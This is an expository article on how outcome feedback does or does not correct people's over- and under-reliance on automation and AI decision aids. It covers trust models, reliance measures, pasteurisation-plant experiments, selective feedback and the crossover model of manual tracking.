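# How visible outcomes correct misplaced reliance on automated systems: evidence from tracking tasks and decision aids

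## What is miscalibrated reliance, and what counts as correcting it?

Miscalibrated reliance means using an automated system more or less often than its performance warrants. The system may be an autopilot, a warning light, or an AI model that recommends a diagnosis, and a person can either act on its output or do the work unaided. Over-reliance means relying on the system when it is wrong or worse than the person, and under-reliance means not relying on it when it is right or better than the person. Older papers call over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse.

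Relying too much on automation and relying too little on it have both had serious consequences. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. It also mentions paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their potential benefits.

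Outcome feedback is information, given after a decision or action, about whether the result was right or how large the error was. It is the obvious remedy for miscalibrated reliance, but it corrects reliance in some settings and does little in others. Explaining why first requires defining what counts as a correction, which is harder than it sounds.

### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

John Lee and Katrina See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, call their work the most cited on trust in automation. Trust is a person's expectation that an automated system will help reach a goal when the result is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen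 and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust a controller completely and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with their tendency to follow its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

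Self-confidence is a person's expectation of how well they would do the task without the system. It is separate from trust in the system and has the opposite effect on reliance. In the experiments that Lee and See review, operators tended to prefer manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. Errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. A person who judges the system correctly can therefore still rely on it too much or too little if they misjudge their own ability.

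Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how well the system performs. Lee and See add the concepts of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, a driver may trust lane-keeping on a dry motorway and distrust it in snow. Lucas and colleagues argue that this framework, developed for machines that did not interact socially, needs extending to systems that converse and work as colleagues. They still compare what a person believes about a system with what it can do.

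### Right on average, wrong case by case

A system's reliability, the share of cases in which it performs correctly, is not enough to determine whether someone should rely on it. An aid that is right 70% of the time is worth following for someone who would be right half the time alone, but perhaps not for an expert. Because the accuracy of both the system and the person varies from case to case, good reliance depends on which is more likely to be right in the case at hand, and averages do not show this.

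How often a person follows an AI's recommendations doesn't determine how accurate their final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. If the person rejects only the wrong recommendations, every final decision is right. If all the rejected recommendations were right, only 33.3% of the final decisions are right.

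Suppose a decision aid, a system that makes recommendations but leaves the final decision to a person, gives advice on 100 cases with two possible answers each. It is right in 90. The person follows 72 of the 90 right recommendations and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Under-reliance is then 18 out of 90, or 20%, and over-reliance is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The person makes 76 right decisions, 72 by following right recommendations and 4 by rejecting wrong ones. The table compares this starting point with four ways the person's behaviour might change.

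| Change in behaviour | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 6 | 20% | 60% | 76 |
| Follows more of everything | 81 | 9 | 10% | 90% | 82 |
| Follows less of everything | 63 | 3 | 30% | 30% | 70 |
| Tells good advice from bad | 81 | 3 | 10% | 30% | 88 |
| Always follows | 90 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 90 |

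The person who follows more of everything now accepts 90 recommendations out of 100 from an aid that is right 90 times out of 100. That is perfect calibration on average, but this person still accepts nine of the aid's ten errors. Only the person who tells good advice from bad now both accepts less wrong advice and rejects less right advice, which is the clearest sense in which reliance can improve. Even so, that person does slightly worse than someone who accepts every recommendation. On a two-way choice, overruling an aid improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled recommendations are wrong. That is hard to achieve with a very reliable aid, and here 9 of the 16 recommendations the person overruled were right.

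Real data can look much like the invented person who follows more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right in 61.8% of cases. People with the richest display, which added separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications and an explanation for each, were right in 66.9%. This second group followed the AI 74.1% of the time, about as often as it was right. Yet they accepted 64.6% of its wrong advice and rejected 22.6% of its right advice, and would have done better (75%) by always copying it. They were more accurate than the first group because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. They overruled wrong advice less often, 35.4% of the time against 43.8%,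 though the differences between displays on those cases were small enough to be chance.

### From an outcome to a changed choice

For feedback to correct reliance, five things have to happen in order. An outcome occurs that bears on the choice. The person sees it in time to use it. The person attributes it to the system or to themselves. That attribution changes an expectation, either trust in the system or self-confidence. The changed expectation affects the next choice. Lee and See do not list these steps, but they model trust and reliance as a closed loop, and the studies they review include problems at every point in it.

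The loop may never start, because a system that nobody uses produces no outcomes. An operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about how the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a controller improves. Outcome feedback only on the option a person chose is called selective feedback, and it can preserve mistaken distrust indefinitely. Systems that only point things out are easier to learn about, because a person can watch which targets the system marks without relying on the marks.

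An outcome can also go unnoticed. The crew of the Royal Majesty missed an error that lasted a whole day before the ship ran aground. People mostly observe automation through a display, so they cannot learn from what the display leaves out. They also tend to check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

People can be good at attributing a failure to its source. In process-control experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Attribution is harder when a person and an aid share a decision. The person in the invented example starts with 24 wrong decisions, 18 from overruling good advice and 6 from accepting bad advice. Someone told only that a decision was wrong must remember what the aid recommended to learn whether to believe the aid or themselves.

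Operators' expectations then have to change, and trust changes slowly. A fault affects trust most when it occurs, and the effect fades over time, a pattern that mathematical models of learning can describe. Low reliability early on also leaves people with less trust and less reliance after the system improves. Even when expectations are corrected, reliance may not change if the operator lacks the time to switch the system on.

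If any of these links breaks, reliance stays uncorrected, and even if they all hold, the result may not be good. People who expect perfection at first may abandon a useful aid when they see it make mistakes. In the invented example, they would accept fewer bad recommendations but also reject more good ones, and correct decisions would fall from 76 to 70.

Errors in tracking tasks tend to show within seconds. One kind of tracking task is continuous control, where a person keeps a cursor or vehicle on a moving reference. In the compensatory form, the display shows only the error, which the person tries to keep at zero. Another kind is multiple object tracking, where a person follows several marked objects among identical moving distractors and the typical error is losing a target. A person using a decision aid may not learn the right answer until months later, if at all.

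### The dispute over measures

Researchers still score reliance in incompatible ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases for experiments on AI-assisted decisions and kept the 22 that used behaviour to measure whether reliance was appropriate. Ten took what they call the traditional view, which asks only whether the final decision follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, which also looks at what the person thought before seeing the advice. Two took the "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed. The same sequence of events can get three different labels:

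| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not applicable | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The disagreement that most affects the numbers is over how to treat cases where a person's wrong first answer matches the AI's wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the appropriateness view, holds that reliance can't be inferred when the person and AI already agree, because the person might have given the same answer alone. That view therefore counts only cases where their answers differ. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who began wrong switched to correct advice.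 Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who began right kept their answer despite wrong advice.

Suppose the invented person had already reached the wrong answer alone in 4 of the 6 cases where they accepted bad advice. The traditional measure still gives 60% over-reliance. The appropriateness measure drops those 4 cases and counts only the 6 in which the person began with the right answer and the aid was wrong. The person kept the right answer in 4 of them and switched to the wrong one in 2, so relative self-reliance is 67% and the failure rate is 33%. The 60% figure measures how often bad advice was followed by a bad decision, while the 33% figure comes closer to measuring the effect of the advice itself.

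Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the traditional definition can also lead to contradictions. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that the person relied on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results have found most of the loss in cases where people accepted wrong advice, which the definition calls over-reliance. Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They compare that level with the one an ideally rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. They divide any shortfall in results into the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell which cases favour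 it.

If nothing in the cases reveals which recommendations are wrong, and a person alone does worse than the aid, then always following the aid is the best available policy. The traditional measure records 100% over-reliance for someone who does this, whereas Guo and colleagues' approach would record none. Their approach seems fairer to the person, but it requires knowing what he or she would have answered unaided, which is far easier to ask in an experiment than in a hospital or on a ship.

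Raees and Papangelis found limited consensus on which measures to use. They also found that few studies follow how reliance develops over time, which is where any correction would appear. Of the 22 studies, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. If an experiment measured only over-reliance, the person who follows less of the advice, right or wrong, would appear to be a success because their over-reliance rate fell from 60% to 30%, even though they now get six more cases wrong.

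## How do outcomes change a person's trust, and when do they never arrive?

How far one success or failure ought to change someone's trust depends on how much evidence they already had. For the simplest case, a system with a fixed chance of being right each time, there is an exact answer. It comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way in probability theory to revise a belief when new evidence comes in:

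expected accuracy = (S × prior + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

The prior is the accuracy the person expected at the start, and S is the weight of that expectation, counted in observations. A prior of 0.9 with S at 10 is equivalent to having watched the system succeed nine times and fail once. If the system then gets two cases right and three wrong, the person's expectation should fall to (9 + 2) / 15, or 0.73. If S is 100, the same five outcomes should lower it only to (90 + 2) / 105, or 0.88. Two people can therefore watch the same failures, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to keep using the system.

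In this formula, the order of the outcomes doesn't matter, and each new outcome counts for less than the one before. If the person with S at 10 sees two more successes and three more failures, the expectation falls from 0.73 to 0.65, half as far as the first five outcomes moved it.

### Recent outcomes count for more

People mostly do not learn this way. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared the Bayesian formula with several other models of learning. They used data from three earlier experiments in which students classified ships on a maritime display with automated advice. After each ship, the students saw the right answer and then estimated the probability that the automation's next answer would be right. In seven of the eight conditions, the automation's reliability changed partway through without warning. The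 students' estimates followed the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome had a large effect on the estimates, which the formula cannot reproduce because it gives old and new outcomes equal weight.

The usual alternative is the delta rule, in which a person corrects the old estimate by some fraction of the latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest outcome − old estimate)

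The model that fitted best in seven of the eight conditions uses two learning rules at once, one with a low learning rate and one with a high rate. Both count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. In the model, the person relies on the slow estimate unless the two estimates differ by more than a threshold. When they do, something seems to have changed, and the person switches to the fast estimate.

In one group of students, for example, the average values were a starting estimate of 0.78, a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.31. Someone with those values would lower the estimate only to 0.76 after one failure, but to 0.33 after a second failure in a row, and would then raise it to 0.74 after a single success. With the same starting point and S at 10, the Bayesian formula gives 0.71, 0.65 and 0.68 for the same three outcomes.

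Students varied a good deal around these averages. For 83% of them, one of the models clearly fit best. Within that group, the Bayesian formula fit best for at most 9% in any condition. A model with no learning fit best for as many as 47%, in a condition where reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for 40 decisions and then recovered. These students' estimates showed no clear sign of the drop, although they saw the right answer every time.

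Giving extra weight to recent outcomes can be reasonable. The formula assumes that the system's reliability never changes, but it may change after a software update or a change in the weather, and old outcomes then deserve less weight. One group of students used an aid that stayed 75% reliable throughout, and the formula was the best description of only 4% of them. But they had no way of knowing that the reliability would stay the same.

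### Failures too rare to see

Some systems fail too rarely for even a good learner to learn much from their outcomes. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses on average, about 61% of people will see no failures in their first 500 uses (0.999^500). The other 39% will see at least one, so the failure rate they observe will be at least twice the true rate. So after 500 uses, nobody's observed failure rate will match the true one. It would take about 3,000 uses for 95% of people to see even one failure.

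A record with no failures also does little to distinguish a good system from an excellent one. Among people who use a system 500 times, about 95% will see no failures if it fails once in 10,000 uses, and about 61% will see none if it fails once in 1,000. A run of 500 uses without a failure is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the better system, even though that system fails a tenth as often. People learn most from outcomes when a system fails often. If it fails one time in ten, they will see about 50 failures in 500 uses, which is enough to estimate its failure rate fairly well.

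These figures also depend on people noticing every failure, but people tend to check a system less when they trust it, as Muir and Moray found in a process-control experiment published in 1996. If a trusting operator notices only half the failures of the system that fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of noticing none over 500 uses rises from 61% to 78%.

### Gao and Lee's model of use

The Bayesian formula and the delta rule describe what a person believes about a system they keep observing. Neither includes the decision whether to use the system, which can determine what there is to observe. Ji Gao and John Lee included that decision in the model they built in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (2006). They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference builds up during deliberation until it crosses a threshold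 and the person acts. They extended it from a single decision to a long series in which an operator chooses between running a process by hand and leaving it to an automatic controller.

Each round begins with the operator's belief about what the controller can do. When the controller's performance is visible, the belief moves towards the truth:

new belief = old belief + (1 / b₁) × (true capability − old belief)

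This is the delta rule again, with 1/b₁ as the learning rate. Gao and Lee treat b₁ as a property of the display. When b₁ is at its minimum of 1, the display conveys everything and the operator learns the truth in a single step. When b₁ is 100 or more, the operator can hardly sense a gradual change. The learning rate stays constant, so the operator doesn't become slower to change their mind with experience, as a Bayesian learner does.

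When the performance is not visible, the belief drifts back to wherever it started:

new belief = old belief + (1 / b₀) × (initial belief − old belief)

The operator also holds a belief about their own skill at manual control, which changes by the same two equations. The two beliefs feed two attitudes, trust and self-confidence:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief about the controller + noise

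new self-confidence = (1 − s) × old self-confidence + s × belief about own skill + noise

The quantity s sets how quickly trust follows belief, from not at all at 0 to immediately at 1. At 0.5, the value Gao and Lee took from earlier work, a sudden drop in belief from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers trust to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55. The noise represents everything else that makes trust vary from moment to moment, such as shifting attention.

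The last step turns attitudes into action:

preference = trust − self-confidence

An operator on automatic control switches to manual when their preference for automation (trust minus self-confidence) falls below a negative threshold, and switches back when it rises above the equivalent positive one. Between the two thresholds, they stay in their current mode. With a threshold of 0.27, which suited Gao and Lee's data, an operator whose self-confidence is 0.7 leaves the controller on until trust drops below 0.43. The threshold makes operators reluctant to switch, in addition to the inertia of trust itself.

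How outcomes change a person's trust depends on which of Gao and Lee's two belief equations applies. One is for systems whose performance is always visible, and the other is for systems whose performance is visible only in use. Air traffic controllers, for example, can see how well a radar is working even when they don't accept its information, but people can't tell how well a photocopier sorts pages without letting it sort some.

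### Two wrong expectations, one correction

A simplified version of the model shows the effect of this difference. In it, capability is the share of attempts that succeed, the operator's manual capability is 0.7 and the operator knows this, and the learning rate is 0.2. There is no noise, inertia or threshold, so the operator uses whichever option looks better. Beliefs don't change when no outcome is visible.

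An optimist who expects 0.9 from a controller worth 0.5 is off by 0.4, and so is a sceptic who expects 0.5 from a controller worth 0.9.

| Rounds | Optimist's belief (true value 0.5) | Sceptic's belief if performance is always visible (true value 0.9) | Sceptic's belief if performance is visible only in use (true value 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.580 | 0.500 |
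| 2 | 0.756 | 0.644 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.664 | 0.736 | 0.500 |

The optimist uses the controller, sees it perform badly, and after four observations believes it is worse than manual control. A sceptic who wrongly distrusts a good controller also needs four observations to change their mind, if they can watch it without using it. But if its performance is visible only in use, the sceptic never switches it on and never learns how well it works. The optimist loses 0.2 of a success in each of four rounds, or 0.8 in total. The sceptic loses 0.2 in every round for as long as the job lasts, which adds up to 20 over 100 rounds.

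So when operators can see how a controller performs only by using it, outcomes correct over-reliance much more dependably than under-reliance. Learning faster doesn't help a sceptic who never uses the controller, because without observations a belief of 0.5 stays at 0.5, even with a learning rate of 0.9. The belief can change if something gets the controller running or a display shows what it would have done. In the full model, random variation in trust can raise it far enough that the operator tries the controller and sees how it performs. Rules and default settings can also get the controller running, for example by starting every shift in automatic mode.

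Operators who underestimate their own manual skill can face a problem similar to the sceptic's, because they may see that skill only when they use it. Suppose an operator could manage 0.7 by hand but believes the figure is 0.4, and has a controller worth 0.5. They use the controller, see all its outcomes, and correctly conclude that it is worth 0.5. Since this is still better than the 0.4 they expect by hand, they keep over-relying on the controller and never find out that they would do better without it.

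Drift would periodically bring the optimist back to the controller. With b₀ at 50, a value that fitted Gao and Lee's data slightly better than the extremes did, each round without information moves belief a fiftieth of the way back to its starting value. The optimist who gave up at 0.664 would be back above 0.7 after nine rounds, try the controller once more, be disappointed, and stay away for another nine. Drift would not lead the sceptic to try it, because the belief that keeps them away is the one they started with.

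Unused systems may not regain their first reputation. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) explains reliance through memory alone. In its model, a person compares the present situation with similar past ones and chooses the option that turned out best. The memory of each outcome fades with the square root of its age, so a failure one step ago is ten times as strong as a success 100 steps ago. If nothing more happens for another 100 steps, the failure is only 1.4 times as strong. Someone who abandoned a system after a run of failures would then judge it on its whole record again, not on a first impression. Under either account, a person whose only memories of the system are bad is unlikely to regain trust in it.

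### Experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of the evidence on inertia and self-confidence comes from a simulated orange juice plant. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the set-up, which John Lee and Neville Moray used. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and could easily switch between the two. At the end of each session, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

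*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant. In the first, a fault affected trust gradually over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous, which is the inertia that s represents. The second tested whether operators' attitudes matched their use of the three automatic controllers. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. The third repeated this result with different faults and found that the individual biases corresponded to general attitudes towards automation. These relationships are strong for research on behaviour, but they don't prove that the attitudes caused the use. Some of the predictive power also comes from the individual biases, which may be unrelated to what the operators saw in the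 plant.

In Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted, consistent with what Muir and Moray later reported. The optimist in the invented example therefore watches more closely after the first few failures, and so learns faster.

*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), a conference paper on the same kind of plant, comes closest to testing both directions at once. It examined faults that damaged one kind of control and left the other working. Operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance spoiled manual control. Some kept going by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Switching on the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain their persistence.

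Lee and Moray attribute operators' persistence with failing manual control to a bias towards staying with it. A lack of information could have contributed, because an operator struggling by hand can see that things are going badly but can't see how well the automatic controller would do. But operators who left failing automation also had to guess how manual control would go, so missing information can't fully explain why operators left failing automation but stayed with failing manual control. Operators could see manual control failing, yet these visible outcomes didn't correct their misplaced reliance on it.

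Dzindolet and colleagues describe the plant studies differently. They say participants seldom switched a subsystem between automatic and manual control during a session, even after it failed. But they also say the subsystem failed periodically under both kinds of control, so a failure was no reason to switch. The two accounts are compatible if operators do stop using a controller when it alone is at fault.

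### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested their own model on data from a later version of the plant. Twenty-four people each ran 38 four-minute trials over three days, during which faults of increasing size affected either automatic or manual control. Some participants heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much operators used the automation, depending on the condition. It also reproduced their tendency to spend a whole trial in one mode rather than mix the two. Correlations between the model and the operators' ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence. Gao and Lee attribute much of the 0.47 to one participant whose self-confidence dropped sharply when the fault began.

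The fitted values suggest that people learn much faster with a good display. Gao and Lee set b₁ at 2 for the informative sound and 10 for the noise, which gives learning rates of 0.5 and 0.1. At those rates, the optimist in the invented example would give up on the controller after two observations with the sound and seven with the noise.

The model's good fit is weaker support than it looks, because Gao and Lee chose several of its values by searching for those that fitted these same data. In the one condition where they checked other values, the chosen ones accounted for 79% of the variation. That figure fell to 35% when they assumed a display so poor that operators could barely learn from it, and to 38% when they assumed that trust ignored belief. It barely changed when they assumed no inertia (77%) or a display that conveyed everything (80%). The operators clearly responded to what they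 saw, but their use of the automation is almost no evidence of how much inertia their trust had. The ratings in Lee's first experiment are better evidence of that.

Gao and Lee then simulated operators who could always see the automation's performance and operators who could see it only while using the automation. The automation performed better than manual control when it worked and worse during faults. Both groups behaved identically until the faults ended. After that, operators who could always see its performance returned to the automation sooner, while the others tended to stay on manual control. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain a conflict in earlier research, where trust in an improved pump controller never fully recovered but participants in other studies returned to repaired automation without delay.

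This explanation is plausible, but their own experiment did not test it. Every trial in the plant began in automatic mode, so all 24 participants saw the controller operate each time, whatever they thought of it. Gao and Lee therefore treated the automation as always visible. Only the simulation included operators who could not see the automation unless they chose to use it.

### When following advice hides its errors

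A person has to use an automated controller to learn about it, but acting on a decision aid's verdict may remove the chance to find out that the verdict was wrong. If a screening system wrongly marks a bag as safe, the guard will discover the error only by ignoring the verdict and searching the bag.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out the consequences of this problem for human judgement in 1978 and restated the argument in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). Their standard example is hiring. A manager who turns down a job applicant hardly ever learns how that person would have done, so nearly all the feedback comes from those hired. How well they do depends not only on the manager's judgement but also on how many applicants would have been good at the job anyway, how few of them the manager picks, and what happens after hiring, since training and encouragement may help them succeed.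 Using a formal model of these factors, Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could learn to be confident in poor judgement, and stay that way, under a wide range of conditions.

They studied people's confidence in their own judgement, but the same arithmetic applies to a machine's judgement. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants could do a job well, and that a worthless hiring aid recommends 20 of the 100 at random. About 16 of those 20 will do well, so a manager who follows the aid sees it succeed 80% of the time. But the aid also rejects 80 applicants, and only 16 of those rejections are correct, so only 32 of its 100 decisions are right. If the manager starts out expecting an accuracy of 0.5, with S at 10, the Bayesian formula raises the expectation to (5 + 16) / 30, or 0.70. The manager has reasoned correctly from the visible outcomes, but the new estimate is further from the aid's actual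 accuracy of 0.32.

If the manager hired some of the people the aid rejected, about 80% of them would do well too, and it would be clear that the aid is useless. The manager has to overrule the aid to learn this, just as a person has to use the photocopier to learn about it. Selective feedback can therefore preserve trust in a screening aid that nobody overrules, as well as distrust of a controller that nobody switches on.

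People may also have trouble noticing the gap. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which participants remembered outcomes as counts, not proportions. To turn a count into a proportion, a person must also keep track of the cases where the event didn't happen, which takes more attention and memory. A manager who can name 16 good hires has a count that leaves out the 64 good people who went elsewhere.

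Knowing about this problem isn't enough to fix it, because testing a judgement can mean accepting losses. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. Better service brings better tips, so his predictions come true whether or not he can really tell. He could test himself by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. If his judgement was right, the test will cost him money. A hospital that overruled a diagnostic aid at random to learn how often it was wrong would face the same trade-off with much higher stakes, and choosing not to learn can be reasonable.

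Later evidence suggests that selective feedback does less harm than this argument implies, at least in simple tasks. *Constructivist Coding*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2007, reports that people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it, because they filled in the missing outcomes from their general knowledge of the task. That works when the general knowledge is sound. But a sceptic who has never tried a controller would presumably fill in the missing outcomes from the same low expectation that kept the controller off, and the imagined failures would confirm that expectation.

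Selective feedback can also inflate trust in a system that people use well. *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, 2020) modelled data from 16 people who each searched aerial images for a target 572 times. On every trial they chose between an instant automated pointer that was right 70% of the time and a perfect one that took five seconds to appear. Information about the age of the data or the number of sensors helped them predict when the instant pointer would fail, and they mostly chose it when it was going to work. They later overestimated its reliability, on average.

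People may have overestimated the automated pointer partly because they chose well when to use it. Suppose the pointer would be right on 70 of 100 trials, and a person uses it on 60 of those and on only 10 of the other 30. They see it succeed on 60 of 70 occasions, or 86%. Blaha and colleagues' simulated user, which stored only the outcomes of its own choices and had no separate mechanism for trust, also overestimated the pointer. An inflated estimate does little harm while the clues that guide these choices remain available. If the clues disappeared and the person relied on the pointer every time, they would expect it to be wrong on about 14 trials in 100, but it would be wrong on 30.

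## Why do mistakes show quickly in a tracking task?

A driver who turns the steering wheel too far sees the car leave the middle of the lane almost at once, and soon sees whether turning back has worked. By contrast, a manager who rejects a job applicant may never find out whether the decision was a mistake. People in a tracking task see outcomes constantly, but those outcomes show how well the car or cursor is following its path, which is not the same as how well the automation is working. Tracking tasks are therefore less ideal for learning when to rely on automation than they seem.

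### The tracking loop

In a continuous tracking task, a person tries to keep a controlled object, such as a cursor, a car or an aircraft, on a reference position or path. The error is the difference between where the object should be and where it is. The person sees the error, decides on a correction and moves a stick or wheel. After a delay the object responds and the error changes, so the person reacts again. Most controlled objects keep moving after the person stops acting, so errors soon build up if the person does nothing.

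Researchers usually summarise a whole run as a root-mean-square error. They square the error at each moment, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring stops errors to the left and right from cancelling out, and it gives extra weight to large errors. If four measurements place a cursor 1 cm right of its target, 1 cm left, 1 cm right and 5 cm left, the squares are 1, 1, 1 and 25. Their average is 7, so the root-mean-square error is about 2.6 cm. A cursor that is always 2 cm off has the same average distance from its target, but its root-mean-square error is only 2 cm.

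The display partly determines what a person can learn from an error. A pursuit display shows the target and the object separately, so the person can see whether a gap opened because the target moved or the object did. A compensatory display shows only the error, so the two causes look the same, as McRuer and Krendel point out in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), a report for NATO's aerospace research group.

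Pursuit displays also help people anticipate. In one demonstration, a person kept reproducing a regular wave after the target, the cursor and the error had all disappeared. But people don't always use the extra information. In one experiment where the stick set the object's speed, people with a pursuit display still responded almost entirely to the error.

### How delay limits correction

McRuer and Krendel describe recordings of a professional instructor pilot who controlled several kinds of simulated object with a small, stiff stick. When the stick set the object's speed, the pilot's movements were nearly a copy of the error, rescaled and 0.14 seconds late. When it set the object's acceleration, the pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. The pilot behaved differently with each object, but the pilot and object together behaved in much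 the same way each time. McRuer's crossover model describes that combination:

Yp(jω) × Yc(jω) = ωc × e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

- Yp is the person's response, which turns errors into stick movements.
- Yc is the object's response, which turns stick movements into motion.
- ω is the frequency of the movement in radians per second. One full cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second.
- j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing.
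- τ is the delay, and e^(−jωτ) makes the response later by that amount.
- Dividing by jω means that corrections add up over time, as they do when a stick sets speed.
- ωc is the crossover frequency, which measures how hard the person and object together correct an error. They follow target movements much slower than ωc closely and hardly follow much faster ones.

The same model is simpler as a statement about speed:

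speed of the object now = ωc × error τ seconds ago

If ωc is 3, an error of 2 cm makes the object move towards the target at 6 cm per second once the delay has passed. The model is an approximation that leaves out the small random movements people add. It also describes people's behaviour better than it explains it. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking* (2021) notes that there is little justification for why people behave this way, except that it is sound engineering.

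A higher ωc corrects errors faster, but the delay limits how high ωc can be. Suppose the error starts at 10 cm, and at each step a person corrects a fixed share of the error they saw one step earlier. A negative error means the object has gone past the target.

| Step | Corrects a quarter of the error | Corrects all of it | Corrects one and a half times the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
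| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0 | −5.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | −10 | −20.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | −10 | −12.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 10 | 36.3 |

The person who corrects a quarter of the error has nearly eliminated it by step 6. The person who corrects all of it reaches the target at step 2, but then reacts to the 10 cm error they saw at step 1 and pushes the object 10 cm too far. The object keeps swinging back and forth indefinitely. If they correct by more than the full error, the swings grow.

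The crossover model has a similar limit: ωc × τ must stay below π/2, or about 1.57. Because corrections take time to add up, the object's movement is already a quarter of a cycle behind the error. If the delay adds another quarter, the correction arrives when the error has reversed and makes the error worse. The limit on ωc is about 11 radians per second at the pilot's delay of 0.14 seconds, but only 3.7 at 0.43 seconds. Overshooting starts well below the limit, once ωc × τ exceeds about 0.37.

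This limit on ωc also limits accuracy. For targets that move fairly slowly, McRuer and Krendel give a rule of thumb:

mean-square error / mean-square target movement = 1/3 × (ωi / ωc)²

Here ωi is the highest frequency in the target's movement. If ωi is 1 and ωc is 2, the root-mean-square error is about 29% of the target's root-mean-square movement. Doubling ωc to 4 would halve the error to 14%, but someone with a delay of 0.43 seconds would lose control. Practice raises ωc until the person's performance settles.

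### A fast loop and a slow loop

Tracking with automation involves two loops. In the fast loop, the person sees the error on the screen and corrects it, often within a second. In the slow loop, the person sees how well they track with the automation and decides whether to keep using it. Misplaced reliance is a problem in the slow loop, so someone can be excellent at correcting tracking errors without ever correcting how much they rely on the automation.

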